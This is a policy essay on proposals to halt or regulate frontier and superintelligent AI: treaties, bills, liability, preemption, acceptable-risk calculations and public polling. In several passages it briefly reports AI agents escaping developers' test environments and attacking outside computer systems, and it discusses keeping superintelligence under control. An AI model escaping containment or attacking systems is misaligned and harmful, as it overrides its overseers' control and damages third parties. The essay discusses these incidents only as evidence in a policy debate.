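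In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control (*Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*). The Statement has more than 134,000 signatures.

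The draft by Scher and colleagues, published the following month, shows what such a prohibition might look like as a treaty. It lists possible conditions for lifting the restrictions but leaves the details open.

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, brought the idea into Congress in September 2026, when they announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. On 2 December Sanders declared AI a national emergency in a Senate speech. Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, points out that only the president can formally do this, and that the bill had not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September. Sanders plans to bring the bill back in January, when Democrats will control which bills get votes.

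| | 2023 letter | 2025 Statement | Draft treaty | Sanders–Casar bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What stops** | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Development of superintelligence | Training above 10^24 FLOP, and research that advances towards superintelligence | Superintelligence permanently, "advanced AI" temporarily |
| **What ends the halt** | At least six months, to be spent on safety protocols | Scientific consensus on safety, and public buy-in | Perhaps years of success in alignment research, consensus that the methods work, controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project | For the pause, a working federal regulator with rules and a review process |
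| **Who decides** | Companies, with governments stepping in if they do not pause quickly | Nobody named | The United States and China, by consensus | Congress and the new regulator |
| **What may continue** | Other AI development and existing products | Anything short of superintelligence | Existing models, smaller training runs (with approval above 10^22 FLOP) and specialised AI such as medical diagnostics | AI that does not count as "advanced", a term the bill's summary leaves undefined |

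The Statement and the draft treaty share a goal but would treat today's companies very differently. Someone could sign the Statement and still support every training run now under way, believing that none will produce superintelligence. The treaty would stop those runs because nobody can be sure they won't produce it.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, may ban more than its name suggests. It defines superintelligence as any AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. Some current models arguably fit that definition. Developing superintelligence could bring up to 20 years in prison or, for a company, what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". A new cabinet-level agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. The sponsors' press release describes systems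 that "surpass human intelligence", which is narrower and fits the bill's purpose better, unless the sponsors mean to outlaw models already on sale.

### Conditions or bans

A halt is meaningfully conditional if its supporters can say what evidence would end it and who would judge that evidence. Sanders's ban on superintelligence isn't conditional, because it is permanent. His pause on advanced AI is conditional, but the condition concerns the government's actions rather than the safety of the models. Depending on their view of AI, a president could prolong the pause by leaving the agency unstaffed or end it by approving weak rules.

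The Statement sets two conditions but doesn't say who decides whether they have been met. "Broad" consensus presumably doesn't mean unanimity, so a few holdouts could not block development forever, but it could mean 70% of researchers or 95%. A legislature could settle this by asking the scientific academies of several countries for a joint assessment, or by surveying researchers and requiring nearly all of them to put the risk below a stated figure. It would also have to decide whether to count researchers employed by AI companies, who know the systems best but may own shares in their employers. Public buy-in is similarly unclear and could mean a poll, a vote in Congress or a referendum, in one country or in many.

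The draft treaty's conditions are the most useful of those proposed because they describe the evidence required, a years-long record of solving alignment problems (problems of making AI pursue the aims its developers intend). But the treaty might prevent researchers from building that record. Amodei argued that researchers could learn little about stronger models from the weak ones of 2023. If the same is true of the models of 2026, even decades of work on them would not produce the required confidence. Researchers could still study existing models, including many trained with far more than 10^24 FLOP, and the globally monitored project could eventually build stronger ones under supervision, which makes the problem less serious. But someone would have to approve crossing the line before the evidence was complete.

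The treaty also leaves the decision to the United States and China, which must both agree to every amendment. Either could therefore keep the halt in force after scientists were satisfied, perhaps because it expected to lose the race that followed. The two could also lift the restrictions together while most experts objected, because the amendment procedure does not require them to consult scientists.

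Critics say that a condition nobody can meet is just a ban. Supporters reply that failure to meet the condition reflects a problem with the technology, not the rule, just as nobody accuses the FDA of banning a drug that fails every trial. This reply is right about a test that developers can attempt and fail. It is less convincing for the agents described by Cohen and colleagues, because our tests are too limited to show whether those agents are safe, and a harmless agent would fail along with a dangerous one. A regulator might still refuse permission, since not knowing whether a system is safe is reason enough when the possible harm is extinction, but it should say openly that it is prohibiting the system.

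The reply has a simpler weakness when applied to the Statement, which appoints no judge. Its condition could remain unmet because nobody had asked whether it was met. Naming a judge and a standard of evidence would fix this, and supporters would lose nothing if they sincerely want development to resume one day.

### Amodei's objection

Amodei argues that a halt is infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes companies can build it safely.

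His own position suggests that the first reason is the main one. He would accept a verifiable pause if it were truly global, so he cannot think that the benefits alone rule one out. Other company heads have said similar things. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January that he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were also pausing, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office. If everyone would stop as long as the others did, the obstacle is reaching an agreement that each side can verify, and calling a pause "infeasible" is partly a prediction that nobody will try to negotiate one.

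Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. American companies would resume only if talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as they could without losing. This plan addresses the fear of handing the lead to an authoritarian state, but it leaves very little time for talks. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a lone American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, whereas Washington and Moscow negotiated on and off for nine years before they signed the START nuclear treaty.

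A halt would have other drawbacks. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up the American lead and creating powers that a government could abuse, such as tracking chips and monitoring researchers. They think the present course carries a greater risk of abuse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. Both dangers are real, but negotiators can at least write limits on surveillance into a treaty in advance.

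The deepest disagreement is over whether companies can build superintelligence safely. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei, who says they can, asserts this more than he argues for it. Lifland thinks that even if AI helps with the research, making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far more than the American lead over China allows.

Amodei adds that if Anthropic ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". This condition reverses the burden of proof in the Statement, whose signatories would stop development until scientists were convinced that it could be done safely. Under Amodei's condition, Anthropic would continue while the evidence remained inconclusive. It would also judge that evidence itself, although it would lose most of its business by deciding to stop.

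## The case against special rules for frontier AI

Without special rules, the companies that build frontier models would still be subject to many laws. Hacking and fraud are crimes whatever tool the criminal uses, injured people can sue, and the FDA already reviews AI used for medical purposes. Opponents of special rules would rather enforce these laws, and extend them where they fall short, than regulate the models themselves.

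The best-known opponent in Washington is David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March 2026 and still advises President Trump. In September he said fear of AI was "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Other people oppose a frontier regime without dismissing that fear. Some distrust the companies asking for one, and others distrust the officials who would run it.

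### Rules that large firms can afford

Much of the cost of complying with a frontier law is fixed. A company has to write a safety framework, hire evaluators and pay lawyers whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million, so the cost is harder for small firms to bear. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that established firms often welcome regulation for this kind of reason.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose compliance costs every covered developer $15 million a year.

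| | Large developer | Smaller developer | Start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Annual revenue** | $20 billion | $600 million | $40 million |
| **Compliance cost as a share of revenue** | 0.075% | 2.5% | 37.5%, or nothing if the law exempts small firms |

Waiting may cost the smaller developer even more. If half its revenue comes from a new model and a review delays that model by two months, the company loses $50 million. The large developer has other products to sell in the meantime.

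Sacks made this argument on 30 November, after Amodei's appeal for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he objected to a threshold of 10^25 FLOP because it is about a hundredth of the compute used to train the leading models. A training run of that size would take about 8.9 million hours on one A100 chip at full speed. At 40% of full speed and an assumed $1.50 an hour per chip, it would cost about $33 million. A well-funded start-up can pay that, so Sacks is right that a compute threshold alone would eventually catch small companies.

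A high compute threshold exempts increasingly capable models, because the computation needed for a given ability falls about threefold a year. If frontier training runs grow fourfold a year, they passed 10^25 FLOP a little over three years ago, and a run of that size today could match one that took nearly 40 times as much computation then. A second test based on revenue or spending protects small firms better than a higher compute threshold would, and both the state laws and Anthropic's June framework have one. Sacks himself wrote in October that some ideas in Anthropic's draft bill "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", in a post reproduced by 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

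Exemptions solve only part of the problem. Frazier (2026) points out in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* that start-ups dispute the claim that revenue thresholds spare them. One plausible reason is that big customers ask every supplier for the same safety documents. The Institute for Security and Technology calls audits and evaluations a "tollbooth" that a start-up reaches just as it tries to join the frontier. In the example above, a company would owe $15 million once its revenue rose from $499 million to $501 million. Legislators could phase the duties in, or subsidise a company's first evaluations.

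### Capture can also make rules weak

High compliance costs are only one form of regulatory capture. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen described companies influencing policy by setting the agenda, and thirteen mentioned direct advocacy. The experts worried mainly that capture would produce no rules, weak rules, or rules that overemphasised some goals.

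OpenAI's blueprint may be an example of agenda-setting. It defines safety as the prevention of catastrophe, which leaves out privacy, discrimination and fraud. The Institute considers this definition defensible but convenient for a company whose everyday products raise those other problems.

Anthropic's October draft shows how rules can become weak. According to Bot Mutiny, it would have let AI companies pay their own evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Bullock, quoted by Hashim, predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Such auditors would be captured by the companies they audit, but abolishing audits would not solve that problem.

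Many critics of the companies therefore want more regulation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He notes that Anthropic was already winning the race it proposed to slow. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) rejects Trump's view that no regulation is needed, as well as a solution designed by Anthropic and OpenAI. Sacks has interests too, since venture capitalists profit from start-ups that would rather not pay for compliance. The capture argument is a good reason to distrust any bill a company drafts, but it does not show that Congress should pass no law.

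### What regulators cannot know

Legislators who write rules for a new technology have to guess which dangers will matter. In about three years, frontier proposals have already dropped disinformation from their main list of dangers and added automated AI research. A wrong guess also wastes safety staff's time. If a law prescribes biological tests in detail, a company will run them even when its researchers are more worried about something else.

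Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, gives an example that doesn't involve frontier AI. Legislators in Utah and Washington State wanted companion chatbots to remind users at set intervals, sometimes every hour, that they were using AI. Nobody knows whether this works, and constant reminders may teach people to ignore important ones. He complains that many state laws neither fund research into their effects nor include a sunset clause, which makes a law expire unless legislators renew it. He also quotes Amodei's own warning, from a January essay, that it is easy to "set rules about the wrong things".

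This argument is strong against rules that prescribe detailed safety measures, but much weaker against a duty to test broadly and report the results, which is how a government would learn that its first guess was wrong. Relying on existing law does not avoid the problem, because courts and companies have to act under the same ignorance.

Frazier would reserve government intervention for "proven, empirical risks at the frontier". That standard has become easier to meet for some dangers since he wrote in January, because AI agents have escaped test environments and attacked outside computer systems. But a danger such as an engineered pandemic might not be proven until the disaster happens.

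### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the most complete argument for controlling AI where people use it. They consider AI important and compare it with electricity and the internet. By "normal" they mean that people can govern it as they governed those technologies, without treating it as a separate and potentially uncontrollable intelligence.

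Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between the invention of a method, the development of products that use it, and the slow adoption of those products by people and organisations. Factory owners took decades to benefit fully from electricity because they had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI, especially in dangerous work such as medicine, where mistakes and regulation slow adoption. These delays would give institutions time to adapt even if the models improved quickly.

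They also doubt that developers can prevent misuse by changing the model. A model can get the same request for a persuasive email from a user selling shoes and a user stealing passwords, because the harmful part may be a link that somebody adds later. Email filters and browsers have access to more of the context, so defences belong there. The same reasoning favours screening orders for synthetic DNA and fixing vulnerable software over trying to keep every capable model out of the wrong hands.

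Narayanan and Kapoor call this approach resilience, and contrast it with nonproliferation, which tries to limit who can have powerful AI. Nonproliferation fails badly when one model leaks, and it leaves society dependent on a few companies whose flaws would affect everyone. But the essay supports some special rules, on transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, so Narayanan and Kapoor could accept much of California's SB 53 while opposing a licence.

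In late 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a statement of common ground with Kokotajlo, Lifland and another member of the AI Futures Project, who expect far faster change. Both groups agreed that if companies soon built and deployed AI much stronger than today's, it would not be a normal technology. They also agreed that governments should watch for explosive progress hidden inside a company. Their disagreement is therefore partly about forecasts. Someone who prefers resilience now can still want officials to be able to detect when it is no longer enough.

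The incidents of summer 2026 are a problem for the theory because some happened before there was any ordinary use to regulate. An agent that breaks out of a developer's test can attack another company before any customer has adopted it. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that ordinary computer security covers this, as it covers a laboratory whose experimental software damages a neighbour's network. That answer works if the developer can contain the agent. It also makes the developer's own precautions important, which a policy aimed at hospitals, banks and email filters would overlook.

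### Liability instead of approval

Sacks would rely on product liability and market pressure. In September he told Anthropic and OpenAI that they were free to slow down, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). But he rejected an exemption from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and an approval process that would supersede product liability.

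Liability has advantages. No official has to predict which risks matter, and a company that harms nobody pays no damages. The developer, who usually knows most about the model, decides which precautions are worth their cost. A precedent supports Sacks's fear that approval would displace liability. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that FDA approval of a high-risk medical device barred most state-law damages claims about the device's safety. A frontier licence could similarly shield its holder unless Congress said otherwise.

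From 9 December 2026, EU rules treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so a victim has to prove a defect and the damage it caused, but not carelessness. Constantin presents this as the choice Sacks wants, but the EU has also kept the AI Act, so it has both liability and frontier regulation. The new rules compensate only individuals, so a power company could not use them to claim for a network that an AI agent had shut down.

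Liability also works badly when the victim cannot trace the harm. After a cyberattack, the victim would have to find out which model the attacker used, then persuade a court to hold its developer responsible for somebody else's crime. The largest disasters would also cost more than any developer could pay. Legislators could require developers to carry insurance, which would give insurers a reason to inspect them, and to keep test records, which would give victims the evidence to sue. Both requirements would be useful, but they would also be special rules for frontier AI.

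Sacks's advice to slow down voluntarily has a similar gap. A company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals, while an agreement among rivals to slow down together may break antitrust law. A statute that binds all of them avoids both problems.

### A power that governments can misuse

A government with the power to block dangerous models could also use that power for bad reasons. It might punish a company whose chief executive criticises the president, or delay a product until the company changes its answers on political subjects. The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic in June showed that officials can quickly remove a model from the market without a published test.

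That episode also counts against doing nothing, because officials used a power they already had. A frontier AI statute could restrain them by requiring published criteria, written reasons and a fast appeal, but only if it also stopped them from using export controls to avoid the procedure. Otherwise Congress would add a new power and leave the old one in place.

Open-weight developers, who publish their models for anyone to download, have an objection that is harder to answer. They cannot monitor every user or withdraw a model later, so a licence that required both would in effect ban them from publishing any model it covered. The losses would include cheaper competition, outside research that needs full access to a model, and services that run without sending private data to an AI company.

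Sacks said in July that treating Chinese open models as tainted by intellectual property theft would "put a dagger through the heart" of American open-source AI, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). He was discussing intellectual property, but his examples also matter for safety licences. Two American companies, Thinking Machines and Cursor, had built on Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model. If a law counted the computation used to train the original model, a start-up could become a frontier developer by making a small change to someone else's model. A better rule would cover the start-up only if its changes materially increased the danger.

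### What delay costs

The losses from delaying frontier AI could far exceed the cost of audits, as two hypothetical examples illustrate. If medicines discovered with frontier AI would eventually prevent 600,000 deaths a year, a rule that set all of them back by two months would lead to 100,000 deaths that could have been prevented. If AI would add one percentage point a year to the growth of a $30 trillion economy, the same delay would leave annual output about $50 billion lower for as long as the lag lasted.

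If clinical trials follow discovery, a two-month delay at the start delays everything after it, even though the trials take years. Delay does little harm only where something else is holding progress up, for example because trial sites are full or hospitals are still learning to use last year's models.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect many such bottlenecks, which makes their argument hard to combine with the claim that delay does great harm. If AI spreads slowly, a short review holds back few benefits. The review would hold back many more if AI were going to transform medicine within a few years, but AI would then look less like a normal technology.

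The losses from regulation also depend on the rule. Publishing a report barely delays a release. While a new model is under review, customers can still buy the older ones, so they miss only the improvement. A halt lasting decades would cause far greater losses.

A model that finds software flaws for attackers can also find them for defenders. If attackers can get an equally capable model elsewhere, holding back the American one leaves power companies and software makers worse protected. A regulator could reduce this harm by letting vetted defenders use the model during the review.

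### The fight over preemption

The US Constitution makes federal law supreme, so Congress can decide whether a federal AI law sets a floor, which lets states demand more, or a ceiling, which overrides state rules on the same subject. Opponents of special rules usually want a ceiling, and in 2025 some tried to block state rules without creating a federal safety regime. That July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot override those laws by itself.

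The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts that federal rules could be useful if they replace the states' rules. In October 2026 it responded to a frontier AI framework from Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington State. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londoño (2026) wrote that a federal framework could help consumers and industry, but only as "a unifying, preemptive statute". He argued that a patchwork of state rules had already proved costly and self-defeating with other digital technologies.

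The patchwork of state laws on frontier safety was still small. California, New York and Illinois use nearly the same definitions, and a company can satisfy their different reporting deadlines by meeting the shortest. California's proposed cap on research compute supports Cato's argument better, because it would affect how companies develop models for the whole country, though people in the other 49 states had no vote on it. Supporters of state laws can fairly reply that Congress could have acted first but did not.

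Anthropic's October draft would have replaced the three state laws. According to Hashim, it was also written to stop state legislatures or courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could not have set standards either, so only Congress could have strengthened the rules. Stanciuc (2026) described the response from safety advocates as a backlash in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Anthropic's head of federal affairs then said that the text had gone to a small number of congressional offices and did not include everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company shows what it would accept when it circulates a bill.

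On 7 December Amodei admitted that the language on preemption was too broad. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, he said that some congressional offices had asked for text and that his team had exceeded its task by producing a complete document, which he had not read. He added that Anthropic's position on regulation had not changed.

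This account of a mistake is believable, but it also illustrates how regulatory capture can happen without a conspiracy. Legislators without enough technical staff ask a company for help, and the company's draft becomes the starting point. By then the proposals had moved away from a federal ceiling on state rules. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden the state safety laws, but the December version, like the two rival bills, would leave stronger state laws in force.

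### Which objections a better law could meet

Only one of these objections could count against every condition, and it depends on the factual claim that frontier models are no more dangerous than ordinary software, or that people at the point of use can always stop the harm in time. If that were true, even cheap frontier rules would waste money. The escapes from test environments make the claim hard to defend, though they do not prove that every model needs a licence. Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience remains strong for fraud, phishing and other harms that society can absorb while it learns.

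Regulating frontier AI involves a trade-off with open weights. Rules with a high threshold and a narrow list of dangers would leave most open developers alone. But if a model could help a novice start a pandemic, then even with an appeal procedure, a government must either forbid its publication or accept that anyone can use it.

The other objections are reasons to design the rules better. Revenue tests protect small firms, sunset clauses force legislators to revisit rules based on a bad guess, and prompt appeals make it harder for a government to punish political enemies. But such protections can go too far, as they did in Anthropic's October draft, which covered few risks, set a high damage threshold and provided for full court review.

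## How much risk is acceptable, and who decides

Two people could agree on every fact about a frontier model and still disagree about whether to allow it, because facts alone don't settle how much risk of catastrophe is worth accepting for new medicines and faster growth. A regulator who approves a model accepts some chance of disaster, even if nobody writes the figure down, while one who refuses it gives up any benefits it would have brought.

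Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, expressed this trade-off as a calculation. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), he asked under what conditions society should continue rapid AI progress or stop it. The working paper behind that article, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), gives the full calculation.

### When to stop a profitable gamble

Jones imagines a society that can use advanced AI for as long as it likes. Each year of use makes everyone richer and carries a small chance of killing everyone. The society should continue as long as

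δ × v(c) ≤ g

- **g** is the yearly growth in consumption per person while the AI is in use.
- **δ** is the chance of extinction per year of use.
- **c** is consumption per person.
- **v(c)** is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption.

The left side is the expected loss from one more year of AI, and the right side is the gain. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and a year's consumption at about $40,000, which makes v(c) roughly 6. With growth of 10% and a 1% chance of extinction, the expected loss is 6% of consumption and the gain is 10%, so the society should continue. If the chance of extinction is 2%, the expected loss rises to 12% and the society should never start. Jones chose both risk figures as illustrations, but experts disagree about the real risk by far more than one percentage point.

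As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them compared with staying alive, so v(c) rises until the gamble stops being worthwhile. In the example with a 1% risk, that happens when v(c) reaches 10. How soon this happens depends on risk aversion, which Jones writes as γ.

If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare. The value of life then rises with the logarithm of consumption, so raising it from 6 to 10 takes a 55-fold increase in consumption (e^4). At 10% growth this takes 40 years. By then the chance that humanity has died out is 1 − e^(−0.01 × 40), or 33%.

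If γ is 2, each doubling of consumption adds half as much welfare as the one before, so welfare has an upper limit however rich people become. With today's consumption set at 1, v(c) equals 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is 57% higher than today. The society should stop at that point, after 4.5 years and a total risk of 4%.

The acceptable risk falls from one in three to one in 25 because of a single judgement about how much people benefit from becoming very rich. Jones leans towards the more cautious values. When γ is 1, infinite consumption would be worth any risk of extinction short of certainty, a result that Jones finds unappealing, as most people surely would.

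### If AI also lengthens life

In a second version, the society decides once whether to adopt AI and faces the whole risk of extinction at that moment. AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year. It may also cut the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, raising life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The last two columns below show the largest one-off risk worth taking.

| Risk aversion (γ) | First version: years of use | First version: total risk | Second version: lifespans unchanged | Second version: lifespans doubled |
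|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** (1.01 in the second version) | 40 | 33% | 35% | 57% |
| **2** | 4.5 | 4% | 4.9% | 29% |
| **3** | 2.4 | 2% | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Longer life makes such a difference because extra years don't lose value the way extra consumption does. Someone who is already rich gains little from more money but a great deal from another century of life. The surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites had median estimates of 5 to 10% for the risk of catastrophe. If γ is 2, a risk of that size is slightly too high when AI brings only wealth, but easily worth taking when it doubles lifespans.

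Jones compares adopting AI now with never adopting it, but most supporters of conditions want to adopt it later and more safely, so his result is a weaker argument against delay than it looks. Suppose that γ is 2, AI would double lifespans, and adopting it today would carry a 10% risk of extinction. On Jones's assumptions, waiting a year would be worthwhile if it reduced that risk by only about half a percentage point. So someone who accepts the 29% figure should still welcome a year of useful safety work. Jones acknowledges that delay and spending on safety could change the answer. Tom Houlden's extension of the calculation, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, allows for a pause before adoption, and its corrected results favour a pause in some cases.

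Future generations enter the calculation only through the discount rate. If AI brings infinite wealth but doesn't lengthen lives, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk towards zero, because more is at stake. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90%. Jones adds up the welfare of everyone who will ever live, so a policy that keeps more people alive at once can outweigh a very high risk of extinction. This strange result is a reason to distrust the method rather than accept the risk.

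Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, while noting that many people think extinction is worse. The formula doesn't account for consent either. Poor people have more to gain from growth, as Jones observes, so they might reasonably accept a gamble that rich people would refuse. But a single planner chooses for both groups, and those who would refuse can't opt out of the risk.

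### Reactors and airliners

Regulators in other dangerous industries set explicit limits on risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects many of them. In American civil aviation, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely may have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. Britain's nuclear regulator considers a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year, and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Many industries use two limits like these. When a risk falls between them, the operator must keep reducing it until the next precaution would cost grossly more than it was worth.

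AI proposals look reckless by comparison. The AI Futures Project's example ceiling for each company is a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month, or about 11% a year. That is over a thousand times the annual risk of one person's death that the British regulator calls unacceptable.

Legislators can't simply copy the aviation figure, because it depends on its unit, the flight-hour, and AI has no equivalent. If 30,000 airliners each flew 3,000 hours a year, a limit of one in a billion per flight-hour would allow one such failure about every 11 years. If people held a billion conversations a day with a model, a limit of one disaster per billion conversations would allow one every day. A limit per model would let a company double its total risk by releasing twice as many models. A yearly limit for each company avoids both problems, but the total risk allowed still grows with the number of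 companies.

How much risk a limit allows also depends on which dangers it covers. American regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million for each of three hazards from a rocket launch: debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three together. A law that set a separate limit for each of the four risk areas in frontier AI would likewise permit roughly four times as much total risk as any one limit does.

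Another difficulty is that the American nuclear limits cover only the risk to individuals within one mile of a plant and to the population within 50 miles. An engineered pandemic or an AI system beyond human control could harm people anywhere, so a regulator would have to count harm worldwide.

The existing figures also don't reflect a settled view of how much danger people should tolerate. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the limits that Koessler and colleagues cite range from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year, depending on the country and the industry. Most regulators seem to have borrowed their figures from elsewhere. Maritime regulators did weigh costs and benefits, but they based the balance on aviation and used company revenue to measure the benefits. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI, because the value of a scientific discovery may never appear in the developer's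 revenue.

### A limit for AI

Koessler and colleagues think companies and regulators should start with the harm they want to prevent. A risk threshold is the highest acceptable probability of a given harm, and a capability threshold is the level of ability at which a model needs more safeguards. Risk thresholds are better in principle because they concern the harm itself, but capabilities are much easier to test. They therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds.

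A government could decide, for example, that a model may add at most one in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills over 1,000 people.

1. Analysts estimate that 20 groups a year will attempt such an attack, and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of success without AI.
2. They estimate that a model able to guide a novice through the hardest steps would raise each group's chance to one in 100,000.
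3. The model would then add 20 × 0.000009, or 1.8 in 10,000, to the yearly risk. This is above the limit.
4. The ability to guide a novice through those steps becomes the capability threshold. A company whose model has this ability must add safeguards before release. If they stop nine groups out of ten from getting help, the added risk falls to 0.18 in 10,000 and the model may go ahead.

The company's examiners then only have to test the model for the ability. But if two groups a year attempt an attack instead of 20, the unprotected model is already within the limit. Nobody knows such numbers well, so Koessler and colleagues say risk estimates should inform decisions but not determine them until the estimates improve.

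Even a rough limit on risk is useful if somebody sets it in advance, because a company that has spent a billion dollars on a model will be tempted to decide that the model's risk is acceptable. The company could still lower its risk estimate to meet the limit, which is why the paper suggests using several outside assessors. A company might also argue that its model adds little danger because rivals will soon release something similar. If every company argues this, all of them can release dangerous models while each claims to have added almost no risk. A regulator therefore has to say in advance whether rivals' models count towards the level from which added risk is measured.

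Official bodies have adopted the idea of risk thresholds without setting numerical limits on risk. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set out the thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" without adequate safeguards. They could define these by capabilities, safeguards or estimates of risk. Governments said they intended to identify thresholds too. The EU's Code of Practice later required signatories to decide whether their systemic risks were acceptable, which leaves the choice of level mainly to the company. The state laws in California, New York and Illinois put numbers on how bad a catastrophe must be, but require only that the risk be "material", which could mean one in ten or one in 10,000.

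Companies still make most decisions about how much AI risk is acceptable, usually without announcing a figure. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimate claim to make these decisions. Regulators at least answer to elected politicians, whereas developers profit from a risk that falls mostly on other people.

### What the public has been asked

Several polls have asked Americans what they would accept. The research firm Bryson Gillette surveyed adults for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a halt, in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). Demand Progress (2025), a progressive campaign group, asked about safety before release. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, made likely voters choose between policies in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The fullest recent results from a pollster with no stake in the outcome are in Quinnipiac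 University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Poll | Date and sample | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette | 29 September–5 October 2025; 2,000 adults | Support for slow, heavily regulated development, and for an immediate pause until safety is proven | Nearly three-quarters for the first, just under two-thirds for the second |
| Demand Progress | 2025; 2,000 adults | Whether companies must "prove their systems are safe" before public release | 76% yes, 12% no |
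| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June 2026; 1,007 likely voters | Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% to 8% for standards |
| | | Mandatory standards or a ban on systems more powerful than today's | 66% to 21% for standards |
| | | A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% to 17% for the ban |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 24–27 September 2026; 1,202 adults | How important it is that the United States establish guardrails | 91% very or somewhat important |
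| | | Independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development" | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| | | What companies should do about the pace, from four options | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |

Few Americans want frontier AI to go unregulated. Advocacy groups can word poll questions to favour their cause, but Quinnipiac got answers similar to theirs, and its question on standards mentioned a drawback.

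Support for a halt varies much more with the alternatives offered. Almost two-thirds of people back a pause when asked about it on its own, and a similar share prefer a temporary ban to no rules. But only 21% chose a ban when mandatory standards were the alternative, and 30% chose to stop when they could slow down instead. Many people who back a pause seem to want some kind of action, not necessarily a halt, so citing the two-thirds figure as public demand for a halt overstates the case.

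The AI Policy Institute's questions about data centres show the same effect more cleanly, because the wording of the ban stayed the same. When the alternative was a local data centre with no AI-specific rules, 57% of respondents chose the ban, compared with 38% when the alternative came with mandatory safeguards.

Respondents can also support conflicting policies. The two Bryson Gillette figures add up to well over 100%, so at least a third of adults backed both regulated development and an immediate pause. Among people who work in AI, heavily regulated development was the most popular option, yet 52% supported unrestricted development, so some must have supported both.

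People are more sceptical of superintelligence, but their opposition is often conditional. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 64% wanted developers either never to build superhuman AI or to build it only after confirming that it was controllable and safe. Slightly under half of that group said never. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of voters in October 2026 opposed companies building superintelligent AI. The AI Policy Institute found that 82% wanted companies to show that smarter-than-human AI could be controlled before building it. At least 48% of its respondents must have both held that view and preferred standards to a ban on stronger systems. They would apparently let development continue for now but stop it short of superintelligence, which is close to what the Statement on Superintelligence demands.

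### What "yes, if regulated" leaves open

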